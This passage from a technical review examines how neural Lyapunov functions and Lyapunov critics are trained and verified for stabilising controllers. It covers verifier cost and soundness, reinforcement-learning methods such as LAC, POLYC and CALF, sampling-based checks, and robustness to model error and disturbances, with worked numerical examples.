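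For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million. At the end of training, 95.6 per cent of them passed without further splitting, and α,β-CROWN verified the rest. Shi and colleagues cut the verifier's time from 144 seconds to 49 by starting it with the boxes from training. Yang and colleagues' networks had taken 1.1 hours to verify, and the new certified region was 16 times as large as theirs.

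Much of the computing time had moved into training. Including training, the whole process took 1.51 hours, compared with 1.24 hours for Yang and colleagues. But for the largest system, a quadrotor that has to estimate its state from a sensor, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8. It also fell for two small systems, from 8.9 minutes to 1.7 for a pendulum and from 13.1 minutes to 3.4 for path tracking.

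### What verifiers have certified

The table shows results as the papers report them. The times for Dai and colleagues and for Yarbrough and colleagues include training, and the others are for verification alone. Shi and colleagues measured the volumes.

| Work | System | State variables | Hidden neurons in V; in the controller | Time | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 10, 10, 4; 6, 4 | about 1 day | largest sublevel set in a box |
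| Dai and colleagues | Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | 16, 12, 8; 16, 8 | 65.7 hours | sublevel set in a small box |
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 16, 16, 8; 8, 8, 8, 8 | 33 seconds | volume 239 |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | none (quadratic); 8, 8 | 1.1 hours | volume 3.3 |
| Shi and colleagues | Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 16, 16, 8; 8 per layer | 1.8 seconds | volume 505 |
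| Shi and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | none (quadratic); 8 per layer | 49 seconds | volume 54 |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint robot arm | 4 | 14, 14, 14; 64 in each of 4 layers | 53 minutes | V decreases in a box with sides of π/4 |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Epidemic in ten populations | 10 | 8, 8, 8; no controller | 77 seconds | all infected shares from 0 to 1 |

As of late 2026, the largest system with a certified neural Lyapunov function appears to be the three-dimensional quadrotor from 2021, which has 12 state variables. Its certificate covers only a neural network approximation of the quadrotor's dynamics. The largest system certified using its exact equations seems to be the epidemic model, which has ten state variables. Li and colleagues found a larger region for a three-dimensional quadrotor, but they have no proof that certifies it.

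Much larger systems can be checked if they consist of many connected parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reduces a large network of similar parts to a small representative network and reuses the small network's certificates. *From Data to Global Asymptotic Stability of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) handles up to 2,000 state variables by combining one Lyapunov function per part, but it uses no neural networks and requires polynomial dynamics. A quadrotor does not divide into weakly connected parts in this way.

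### What drives the cost

Halving a box along every state dimension produces 4 boxes for a pendulum, 64 for the planar quadrotor and 4,096 for the three-dimensional one. But dimension is only part of the difficulty. In Shi and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN had to check 12 boxes for a pendulum with a strong motor, 14,196 for the same pendulum with a weak one, and 154 million for the planar quadrotor. With a weak motor, V can decrease only slightly at some states, so the bounds there have to be very tight.

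Larger and deeper networks are also harder to check. In bound propagation, each layer adds error to the bounds. In Hyperlyve, the expected number of pieces for a random network with m neurons and p state variables grows like mᵖ/p!. With 24 neurons and ten state variables this is about 17 million, but the trained network for the ten-population epidemic had only 107 pieces in its box. The Lorenz network, with three state variables and 48 neurons, had 10,868. The epidemic models are therefore much easier to check than one would expect from their dimension, and Hyperlyve's success on them does not show that it could handle a robot with ten state variables.

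A verifier can bound a smooth function more tightly by using its derivatives. A bound based only on ranges of values has an error roughly proportional to the width of the box. If the bound also uses the slope, the error is proportional to the square of the width. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore requires boxes 100 times narrower with the first bound, but only 10 times narrower with the second. In six dimensions, the first then needs 10¹² times as many boxes and the second 10⁶ times as many. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) bounds second and third derivatives for this reason and reports substantially shorter verification times, but the computation required still grows rapidly with dimension.

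No verifier is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking either positivity or decrease for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A violation is therefore easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can efficiently rule out violations for every network.

### Unproved, false and wrongly proved

A verifier that does not finish proves nothing about V. In the example worked by hand, the bound of 0.14 failed to prove a true statement. A violation is a specific state from which V rises at the next step, and computing V at both states confirms it. Training should use only confirmed violations, because a false counterexample pushes the network to correct an error it does not have. A confirmed violation rules out the candidate V, but the system may still be stable.

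*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true statement. Unsoundness is the more serious flaw, because incompleteness only wastes time while an unsound verifier can certify a controller that crashes.

Rounding can make a verifier unsound. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a calculation can depend on the order of its steps. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for such errors in networks that classify images. They found inputs that violated properties a complete verifier had reported as proven, and they built networks that made an incomplete verifier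 give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* adds that even a careful verifier usually models a network in exact arithmetic, which leaves out the deployed network's own rounding. For a Lyapunov function, the danger is greatest near the equilibrium, where the decrease is no larger than the rounding error.

Programming mistakes can leave much of a region unchecked. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* reported a certificate for a six-state aircraft model that excluded only a small box around the origin, where every coordinate is below 0.1 in magnitude. Yang and colleagues found that the code excluded every state with at least one coordinate below 0.1 in magnitude. If each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, the intended exclusion covers a millionth of the volume, and the actual one covers 47 per cent. After the original group corrected the code, training on this system no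 longer succeeded.

As a safeguard, the solver can produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes this feature in dReal, which produces logical proofs that an interactive theorem prover can verify.

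## Lyapunov critics learned from experience

A verifier needs the system's equations, but most reinforcement learning agents have only a record of the transitions they have experienced. Since 2020, several groups have trained a network on such records to act as a Lyapunov function and used it to guide the policy. They call this network a Lyapunov critic, after actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with a critic that evaluates it.

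### The Lyapunov actor-critic

Han, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee* (2020). Its critic L(x, u) is the sum of a network's squared outputs, so it is never negative. Unlike the network of Richards and colleagues, it can be zero at states other than the equilibrium.

The group trained the critic towards one of two targets. One is the discounted value function, which, as the first section explained, may rise even when the system converges. (The paper's formula takes the highest critic value over all next actions, which for a cost would mean assuming the worst action.) The other is the total cost over a window of N steps. Moving the window forward by a step drops the present cost and adds the cost just beyond the window, so the total falls exactly when the added cost is lower than the present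 one.

The policy must then satisfy, on average over the recorded transitions,

L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u) + αr ≤ 0,

where α is a positive number that sets how fast L has to fall. Suppose that L drops from 5.0 to 4.9, the cost is 0.4 and α is 0.5. L has to fall by 0.2 and falls by only 0.1, so this transition misses the requirement by 0.1.

A multiplier λ enforces the condition, much as in the Lagrangian methods for cost limits. The policy's loss is λ times the average of the condition's left-hand side, plus a term that keeps the actions random enough to explore. No other term in the loss favours low costs, so training aims for any policy that meets the condition rather than the one with the lowest cost.

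### Stability in mean cost

Han and colleagues prove a theorem about stability in mean cost, which means that the expected cost goes to zero over time from every starting state whose cost is at most some number b. In stabilisation tasks, the cost is the expected distance from the origin at the next step. The definition does not limit how far the state moves from the origin before it returns, so it does not imply stability in Lyapunov's sense.

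The theorem has two conditions. At every state, L must lie between two positive multiples of the cost. And on average over the states that the policy visits in the long run, L must fall by at least α times the cost:

E[L(x') − L(x)] ≤ −αE[r(x)].

The theorem also assumes that the probability distribution of the state converges to a unique limit, that every state in the region has some chance of being a starting state, and that the probability density always stays below a fixed bound. Han and colleagues present the result as a way to avoid checking infinitely many states, because one inequality about an average replaces a separate inequality for each state.

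But taking the average removes L from the condition. Once the distribution has settled, x and x' have the same distribution, so E[L(x')] equals E[L(x)] and the left side is zero. The condition then reduces to αE[r(x)] being at most zero. Costs are never negative, so the long-run average cost must be zero, which is essentially the theorem's conclusion. Whether the condition holds does not depend on which L the agent has learned, and checking it is no easier than checking directly that the cost vanishes.

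The bound on the density causes a separate problem. If x' = 0.5x and the starting states are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each step halves the width of the interval containing the states, so the density doubles every time and eventually exceeds any bound. The same happens in any system whose state converges to a single point, so the assumption excludes the systems that the theorem is meant for.

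With finite episodes, the average can also hide failures. The intermediate values of L cancel, so the average change over an episode of N steps is the last value minus the first, divided by N. Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes of 100 steps, all from states where L and the cost are both 1. In 99 episodes both drop to zero after one step, and in the other both climb steadily to 50. The average change over the 10,000 transitions is (−99 + 49)/10,000 = −0.005, and the average cost is 0.26. With α = 0.01, L has to fall by only 0.0026 on average, so the condition holds even though one episode in a hundred diverges.

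In practice, LAC samples from a buffer that also contains transitions from earlier policies. Han and colleagues call their estimate of the condition unbiased, but it would be unbiased only if all the data came from the current policy.

*Lyapunov-based reinforcement learning for distributed control with stability guarantee* (2024) extends the theorem to systems made of interconnected parts. Each part has its own actor and critic, and the parts exchange a small amount of information during training.

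### Robustness tests

The experiments support LAC more strongly than the theorem does. Han and colleagues tested it in simulation on a cart balancing a pole, a swimming robot, a running robot, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and two gene networks. In the gene networks, the agent had to make a protein's concentration follow a reference signal. They trained each method ten times per task from random starting weights. The main baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method with no stability condition.

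LAC found a stabilising policy in every run. SAC reached similar costs on the cart and three of the robots, but did worse on the four-legged robot and sometimes failed on the gene networks.

After training, the group varied the length of the pole and the parameters of the gene network. LAC's policies still worked, but SAC's failed. The group also applied external forces to the systems, running 100 trials at each strength. On the cart, LAC dropped the pole less often than both SAC and a linear-quadratic regulator, which had the advantage of a model. On the robot arm, LAC and SAC performed equally well. The group also trained agents on a reference signal with a period of 200 steps, then tested them on signals with periods of 150 and 400 steps and on two constant signals. LAC followed all four, but SAC could not follow some of them. The group had excluded SAC's failed training runs from these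 comparisons, which biased them in SAC's favor.

Han and colleagues' adaptation of Chow and colleagues' method hardly withstood any disturbance, but the original method was designed to enforce cost limits rather than to ensure stability.

LAC's robustness also depended on the critic's target. The group hit the cart with sudden forces of 80 to 150 newtons and compared targets with windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps against the value function, which has no fixed window. Policies trained with longer windows were less robust. Since every version enforced the same decrease condition, that condition alone cannot explain how robust the policies were.

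### Tolerating small violations

LAC's cost has to measure distance from a target, which rules out tasks such as running as fast as possible. Chang and Gao removed this restriction in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*. Their agent, POLYC, has one critic for the ordinary reward and a separate Lyapunov critic that does not use the reward. They train the Lyapunov critic on the loss from *Neural Lyapunov Control* and estimate the rate of change of L from consecutive states as (L(x') − L(x))/Δt.

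POLYC builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it turned out better than expected. Chang and Gao replace the advantage A with

(1 − β)A + β min(0, −rate of change of L).

For example, let A be 1 and β be 0.2. If L falls, whether quickly or slowly, the new advantage is 0.8. If L rises at a rate of 2, the advantage drops to 0.4, so the agent reinforces the action less.

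A network that outputs zero everywhere still has zero loss, and without a model no solver can reject it. Chang and Gao acknowledge that they cannot certify their critics as true Lyapunov functions. They rely instead on a 2020 theorem by Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky about "almost Lyapunov" functions, which may violate the decrease condition in small regions.

The theorem concerns the states where L lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. In most of these states, L must fall at a rate of at least aL, for some positive a. In the remaining regions, L may fall more slowly or even rise, as long as any rise is slow enough and each connected region has a volume of at most ε. Under these conditions, trajectories that start slightly inside the outer level stay within it and end up close to the inner one. The margin at both levels is hε^(1/n) + gε, where n is the number of state variables and h and g are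 constants.

Pockets have to be small because a large one could trap the state. For example, suppose the state is a single variable x, with L(x) = x² and a = 1. Near x = 2 but outside any pocket, the state must move towards the origin at a speed of at least about 1. If the velocity changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, it cannot fall to zero inside a pocket narrower than 0.4, so the state passes through. A wider pocket could contain a second equilibrium, where the state would stop.

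This argument requires a Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, which an agent without a model does not have. The permitted pockets also shrink quickly as the number of state variables grows. If h is 1 and g is negligible, a margin of 0.1 allows pockets with a volume of 0.01 for a pendulum, but only 10⁻¹² for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Chang and Gao look for violations on a grid. Ten cells per axis would give a trillion cells for the quadrotor, so their check of its critic probably covers only part of the state space.

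In their experiments, POLYC learned to fly this quadrotor along a path, but LAC did not. Both methods stabilised a pendulum without letting it fall, while SAC and PPO let it fall and then swung it back up. The pendulum results also show that a violation of the conditions can come from the critic rather than the policy. LAC's critic had many violations near the origin, yet its policy stabilised the pendulum in every sampled trajectory.

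All the methods learned to steer a simulated car along the training path, but POLYC generalised well to a new one. Chang and Gao credit the region of attraction described by its critic for this. On two walking robots, POLYC learned about as fast as SAC and usually faster than PPO over five random seeds, and held a better posture. The Lyapunov critic for the robots only kept the joints near an upright position, so it did not conflict with the reward for moving forward.

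### Reusing old data

POLYC learns from transitions that its current policy has produced, so it needs a lot of new data. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the Lyapunov critic to also learn from older data. Their critic depends on the action, as in LAC, and they measure its change as L(x', π(x')) − L(x, u), where u is the recorded action that took the system from x to x' and π(x') is the action the current policy would take next.

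They also require L to fall at a minimum rate μ. A network that outputs zero everywhere then has a loss of at least μ, so training no longer favours it. But a system that converges gradually cannot meet this requirement at every state. Because L never goes below zero, falling at rate μ would bring the state to the target within L/μ seconds, whereas the system x' = 0.5x, which halves the state at each step, approaches the target without ever reaching it.

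Gill and Constantiescu recognise that the loss cannot reach zero, because L cannot fall further at the equilibrium. They propose checking stability with μ = 0, which again accepts the zero network. They nevertheless say elsewhere in the paper that the stricter loss certifies stability when it converges to zero.

Gill and Constantiescu added the critic to SAC and PPO. On a pendulum, the SAC version earned the highest reward of five methods over 10 random seeds and learned fastest, within 100,000 training steps. Its critic also violated the decrease condition least often along simulated trajectories. On a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the PPO version reached about the same reward as POLYC sooner. They tuned μ and the critic's weight by hand, tested only in simulation and did not measure the bias from old data. They write that the method "currently lacks theoretical support".

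LAC and POLYC remain the standard comparisons for newer work. *MSACL* (2025), which learns from several steps at a time, uses both as baselines. Its comparison with LAC is slightly uneven because LAC's cost in those experiments omits control effort, while MSACL's reward includes it.

### How much a sample can rule out

Suppose a Lyapunov critic decreases at all of 3,000 states drawn independently from some distribution. If a share p of the distribution violated this decrease condition, the chance of drawing no violation would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. With 95 per cent confidence, then, up to about 0.1 per cent of the distribution may still violate the condition.

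A trajectory can easily pass through that part. If each step had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of landing there, a trajectory of 1,000 steps would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once. Real steps are not independent, however, and the violating states may lie where no trajectory goes or on the only route to the equilibrium.

The clipped system from the first section, which converges only from states between −2.5 and 2.5, shows how serious a rare violation can be. Only 0.04 per cent of the range from −2.501 to 2.501 lies outside the region of attraction, but every trajectory that starts in that part diverges. If 3,000 states are drawn uniformly at random from the range, there is about a 30 per cent chance that none of them falls outside the region.

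The bound is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million samples. It also holds only for independent samples that were not used in training. Consecutive states of an episode resemble each other, and a critic fits its training states better than others. With a known Lipschitz constant, the check at each sample could also cover the states around it, as in Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid check, but obtaining the constant again requires knowledge of the dynamics.

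### Objections to critics as proofs

Pavel Osinenko and several co-authors have criticised stability claims that rest on a learned critic. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin, 2021) examines a related family of actor-critic methods from adaptive control. These methods add a term to the actor that is supposed to compensate for the networks' errors, and their stability proofs use the value function. The paper identifies a flaw in these proofs and gives a counterexample to the control scheme itself. It does not address LAC, but it shows that a stability proof can fail at the point where a network replaces an exact value function.

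*Reinforcement learning with guarantees*, a 2022 review by Osinenko, Dobriborsci and Aumer, covers Lyapunov methods and two alternatives: supervisors that block bad actions, and model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, the 2022 review mainly surveys the challenges of giving guarantees with and without a model.

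Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) add in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* that a trained approximation of the value function may not fall at every step, even where the exact function would. Constraining the critic to decrease does not solve the problem, because there may be steps at which no weights satisfy the constraint. An earlier paper, *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (2020), proved that the state ends up near the origin, but only by assuming its constrained updates always have a solution.

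### Falling back on a known stabiliser

When an update has no solution, CALF hands control to a second controller already known to stabilise the system.

1. Observe the new state and find the action with the lowest value under the last accepted critic.
2. Look for new critic weights whose value at the present state is at least ν below the last accepted value and lies between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the origin.
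3. If such weights exist, accept them and let the critic's action go ahead.
4. Otherwise keep the old weights and let the known controller act.

The proof is mostly a count of accepted updates. Each one lowers the critic's value by at least ν, and the value cannot go below zero. If the value starts at 20 and ν is 0.05, the agent can accept at most 399 updates. After that, the known controller acts at every step and brings the state to the goal. The proof holds however badly the critic has learned, and it requires no model of the dynamics.

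The resulting bound on the arrival time is weak because each accepted update may undo the known controller's progress. If that controller needs up to 200 steps to reach the goal, the bound is 399 × 200 = 79,800 steps, or more than two hours at ten steps per second. A larger ν lowers the bound but gives the agent fewer chances to use what it has learned.

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and a controller that reaches the goal from every state. It needs the second assumption because the agent may take the system to any state before the controller takes over. Osinenko and colleagues refer readers to separate work on random disturbances and on controllers that succeed only from some states.

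They tested CALF on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had 30 seconds to reach a target. Near its route was a high-cost patch of ground where it could move only very slowly. Over 25 random seeds, CALF reached the target in every episode and learned to drive round the patch, which the known controller did not take into account. Its cost was lower than that of the known controller and of a predictive controller that planned 10 steps ahead, but not lower than that of one that planned 15 steps ahead with a model. Sarsa, the learning method on which CALF is based, never reached the target alone. An episode has only 300 steps at ten steps per second, so the theorem's worst-case bound is unlikely to explain why CALF always arrived within 30 seconds.

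Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, requires a known model but not a known controller. The agent adjusts the critic's parameters as the system moves, so the critic's value can fall even while the state moves away from the target. A fixed lower bound on the critic, which depends only on the distance from the target, limits how far parameter changes alone can lower the value. If the value goes to zero, the state must therefore reach the target.

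The state converges if the agent can always find a suitable parameter change, but it is not guaranteed to find one. Osinenko gives the example dx/dt = x + u, with L(x) = θx², the action u = −2θx and θ limited to the range from 0.1 to 1. At θ = 0.75, the system becomes dx/dt = −0.5x and converges. At θ = 0.1, it becomes dx/dt = 0.8x, and L rises. Only a smaller θ could lower L at that moment, but θ is already at its minimum. The agent can therefore fail to find a suitable change even when the family of critics includes one that stabilises the system.

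In simulation, the method swung up and balanced a pole on a cart from all 600 sampled starting states. By the same calculation as before, up to 0.5 per cent of starting states could still fail. Osinenko presents this as numerical evidence, not a global guarantee, and proves only a local result near the upright position. The method needed less computing time than a nonlinear predictive controller, but it took longer to settle and moved the cart farther.

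### Certifying a policy after training

An agent can also train without any stability condition, leaving the certificate for later. Long and colleagues start from a finished policy and its value function, which may fail the decrease condition because of discounting. They add a second network to the value function as a correction, plus a small multiple of the squared distance from the origin to keep the candidate L positive. A third network chooses weights σ₁, …, σ_M for the next M steps. The weights must average at least 1, and the candidate must satisfy

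[σ₁L(x₁) + … + σ_M L(x_M)]/M < L(x),

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states.

Suppose L goes from 10 to 12 and then to 6. The ordinary decrease condition fails at the first step. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average is (0.4 × 12 + 1.6 × 6)/2 = 7.2, which is below 10, so the new condition holds. Because the weights average at least 1, the new condition can hold only if L falls below its present value within the next M steps. Repeating the argument from the state where it does gives a sequence of falling values, although L may rise in between. If the policy is Lipschitz and the condition holds at every state other than the origin, the origin is asymptotically stable.

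This suits a pendulum with a weak motor, which has to swing away from the top before reaching it. Long and colleagues used M = 15 for pendulum policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, a method that plans with a learned model, and the condition held at all 10,000 test states. For a cart swinging up a pole, they used M = 20, and the condition held at all 1,000,000 test states for SAC and TD-MPC. The PPO policy failed to stabilise this system from some states.

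They describe these policies as certified, but the evidence again comes from a sample. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 0.03 per cent of the states could still be in violation for the pendulum, and up to 0.0003 per cent for the cart. The method also excludes a small ball around the origin, because trained policies often settle near the equilibrium instead of at it. The tests do not require the system's equations, but they do require a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

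Long and colleagues obtained proofs only for other controllers, which they trained together with the Lyapunov candidate using known equations and fixed weights. They checked these controllers with the verifier α,β-CROWN. The table shows the volume of the certified regions.

| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
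| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

Looking further ahead doubled the pendulum's region but enlarged the other two by only about 10 per cent. It also slowed verification, because the verifier has to bound every intermediate state. For policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, the verifier would have to bound the states over 15 or 20 steps, as well as the network that chooses the weights. Long and colleagues consider this too demanding for existing tools.

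## Certificates under model error, disturbances and partial measurement

A certificate proves that V falls throughout a region, but only for the model's equations, which no real machine follows exactly. Friction differs from its assumed value, wind disturbs the motion, and sensors measure only part of the state. In Dai and colleagues' quadrotor simulations, for example, V sometimes rose when they used the original equations instead of the certified approximation. To apply a certificate to a real machine, the designer needs a bound on how far the machine can deviate from the model, and a proof that V falls by enough to offset that deviation.

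### The margin argument

Suppose that V falls by at least m in one step of the model, that K is a Lipschitz constant of V, and that the real next state is never more than e away from the predicted one. As in Berkenkamp and colleagues' bound U, V at the real next state then exceeds V at the predicted one by at most Ke, so

V(real next state) ≤ V(x) − m + Ke.

V therefore falls on the real system wherever m is greater than Ke. The error can have any cause, such as a wrong parameter or a gust of wind, and it can change at every step.

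In the clipped system from the first section, the model is x' = 1.2x + u, and u is −0.7x clipped to [−0.5, 0.5]. Let V(x) = |x|, so K = 1. V drops by 0.5|x| per step up to |x| = 0.71, and by 0.5 − 0.2|x| beyond that. If e is 0.05, the drop exceeds the error when |x| is between 0.1 and 2.25. With a perfect model, V drops whenever |x| is between 0 and 2.5.

The argument fails near the equilibrium and near the boundary of the region of attraction, because the drop shrinks to zero at both. A better proof could not fix this, since a constant push of 0.05 does change where the state settles. Near the origin the dynamics become x' = 0.5x + 0.05, which settles at 0.1, and at 2.25 the same push holds the state in place. From any start below 2.25 in size, the state converges to the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. Once inside, it cannot leave, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 is 0.1. The certificate now guarantees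 only that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

The state converges to the origin only if the error vanishes there. If the only error is that the coefficient 1.2 may be off by 0.05, then e is 0.05|x|, which is smaller than the drop of 0.5|x| however close the state is to the origin.

The choice of V also matters. With V = x², the slope reaches 5 in this region, so for e = 0.05 the drop has to exceed 0.25. Near the origin V drops by 0.75x², which exceeds 0.25 only when |x| > 0.58. Most of this loss comes from using one slope bound K for the whole region, although x² is almost flat near the origin. A calculation with the actual values of x² brings the threshold back to 0.1.

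### Dynamics learned by a neural network

In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) apply the margin argument to systems whose equations are unknown. One network, φ, learns the dynamics from sampled states, actions and rates of change. They train a second network, V, together with a controller, much as in *Neural Lyapunov Control*. The solver dReal must then prove that V decreases at a rate greater than β under the learned dynamics φ.

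The error of φ at an unsampled state-action pair has three parts. Let the nearest sample be at most δ away. Between the two pairs, the true dynamics change by at most K_f δ and the network's output by at most K_φ δ, where K_f and K_φ are their Lipschitz constants. At the sample itself, the two differ by at most α. If the slope of V is at most M, the certificate carries over to the real system when

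K_f δ + α + K_φ δ < β/M.

For a vehicle following a circular path, the paper gives K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001, α = 0.007, M = 4.43 and β = 0.1. The left side of the condition is 0.0223 and the right side is 0.0226, so it holds by about 1 per cent. For a pendulum, the learned network's Lipschitz constant is 634, while the true system's is below 34. The network's constant accounts for more than four fifths of the error bound.

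The samples were probably not that dense. The vehicle's states lie within 0.8 of the origin and its steering input between −5 and 5. Placing a sample within 0.0001 of every combination takes at least 4.8 trillion samples. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million for their simplest system, an oscillator without an input. Covering only the actions that the finished controller takes would need far fewer samples than covering every combination.

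The method also requires more knowledge of the system than the title suggests. The designer has to know K_f and the linear approximation of the dynamics at the origin. In the experiments, the group computed K_f from the true equations. The samples contained no noise.

The solver again leaves out a ball around the origin. The paper's formula gives this ball a radius of 0.32 for the vehicle, in a region of radius 0.8. Zhou and colleagues prove convergence to the origin itself by assuming that a quadratic Lyapunov function, derived from the known linear approximation, covers the ball.

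The ball can hide the fact that the origin is not an equilibrium, as it does for their own controller. The printed numbers imply a speed of 1, at which staying on the unit circle requires a turning rate of 1. At the origin the printed controller gives 5 tanh(0.1974), or 0.974, because it uses the arctangent of 0.2 where the formula needs the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The nearest equilibrium lies about 0.0009 off the path. This hardly matters for a vehicle, but it contradicts the theorem's claim of convergence to the origin. When the group tested V in simulation on the true equations, it found V valid for all three systems, each with two state variables.

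### Disturbances of bounded size

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* replaces the single constant K with the slope of V at each state. The dynamics are dx/dt = f(x, u) + d, where the disturbance d can vary over time but never exceeds a known size ε(x). The verifier has to prove

∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)‖ ε(x) < 0

at every state outside a ball of radius μ. The second term is the most that the disturbance can add, which happens when it pushes straight up the slope of V.

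The state may leave this ball again, so the guaranteed neighbourhood is larger. Suppose that V lies between 0.5‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², and that μ is 0.3, as in the paper's pendulum experiment. V can be as high as 0.18 at the edge of the ball, and the sublevel set for 0.18 can extend 0.6 from the origin, so the theorem guarantees only that the state ends up within 0.6 of the origin.

The pendulum experiment included an oscillating torque of 0.1 newton metres and some friction as disturbances. The certified region filled 72 to 75 per cent of the region of interest, compared with 29 per cent for a function trained as in *Neural Lyapunov Control* and 23 per cent for LQR. The motor was stronger than gravity, which makes the task easier.

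The method was tested on six simulated systems. With a two-layer V, proving the decrease condition took 0.7 seconds for the pendulum, 13 seconds for a cart balancing a pole, 8 minutes for a planar quadrotor and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables. dReal did not finish the quadrotor case in six hours.

The same paper states that the method does not certify an unknown system, because the guarantee holds only if the bound ε(x) does. If the bound comes from a Gaussian process and holds with 95 per cent probability, so does the certificate. The paper does not explain how to find such a bound, which may be the hardest step on a real machine.

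### Unknown parameters and obstacles

Sometimes the form of the equations is known but the value of a parameter is not, such as the mass of a delivery drone, which may differ from flight to flight. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) look for one V that works for every parameter value in a given range. V must also be at most a constant c at safe states and above c at unsafe ones. A drone that starts at a safe state and always lowers V then avoids the unsafe states on its way to the goal.

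If the dynamics depend linearly on the parameters, it is enough to check the Lyapunov decrease condition at the extreme parameter values. Suppose dx/dt = θx + u with θ between 0.8 and 1.2, V(x) = x² and u = −2x. V changes at the rate −2.4x² when θ is 0.8 and −1.6x² when it is 1.2. For any θ in between, the rate is a weighted average of these two, so it is also negative. The same action has to work for both extremes because the controller has no access to θ.

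While the system runs, an optimiser solves a small problem to find the action closest to a standard controller's choice among those that lower V for every extreme value. If no such action exists, the optimiser allows a violation at a high penalty, and the system keeps running without a guarantee.

This approach leaves a lasting error near the goal. A 1.0 kg drone needs 9.8 newtons of thrust to hover, and a 1.5 kg drone needs 14.7. A controller whose only inputs are the drone's position and motion applies the same thrust to both at the goal, so at most one of them can hover there. A controller that also receives the parameter as an input avoids this error. *Neural-NPV Control* gives both its controller and V the current wind force, and its simulated quadrotor reached the equilibrium from all one million sampled starting states, even when the wind changed faster than in training. However, the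 method assumes that the wind force is known at every moment.

Dawson and colleagues compared their controller with robust model predictive control (MPC), which allows for disturbances when it plans. Each simulated run used random parameter values and counted as a success if the system stayed safe. The planar quadrotor also had to come within 0.3 of its goal.

| Task | Learned V: success, error, time per action | MPC: success, error, time per action |
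|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 100%; 0.46; 10 ms | 100%; 0.10; 316 ms |
| Drone close to the ground | 100%; 0.13; 13 ms | 100%; 0.21; 247 ms |
| Segway passing under an obstacle | 100%; 0.04; 4 ms | 21%; 1.40; 215 ms |
| Planar quadrotor among obstacles | 83%; –; 19 ms | 53%; –; 277 ms |
| Satellite docking | 100%; 0.14; 8 ms | 39%; 6.38; 187 ms |

MPC was at a disadvantage because it used linear models. It also needed more than the 100 milliseconds available per action and would have failed in real time, so the group slowed the simulation down for it.

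The group trained its functions on random states but did not verify them. It found small violations at scattered places, which it excuses with the same theorem on almost Lyapunov functions that Chang and Gao use. It also concedes that good results do not replace a proof. With the planar quadrotor, 17 per cent of the runs failed. A V that met the conditions everywhere would have ruled out collisions and, given enough time, brought the quadrotor close to its goal in every run.

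### A shield for an adaptive controller

An adaptive controller estimates unknown parameters, such as the weight a robot arm is carrying, while it runs. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, add a correction learned with SAC to such a controller. A shield replaces each proposed torque with the nearest one that, according to a learned model, makes a learned Lyapunov function V fall at a rate of at least αV. They prove that V falls exponentially on the real arm if the model's error is at most δ, the slope of V is at most M, and the shield raises the required rate to αV + Mδ.

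The proof requires a torque that meets the tightened condition at every state, but no torque does so at the origin. V and its slope are both zero there, so no torque affects V, and the condition becomes 0 ≤ −Mδ, which holds only if the model is exact.

The theorem does not fit the task either. V is zero only when both the joint angles and the tracking error are zero, so an exponentially decaying V would bring the arm to a fixed position, but in the experiments the arm has to follow a moving reference.

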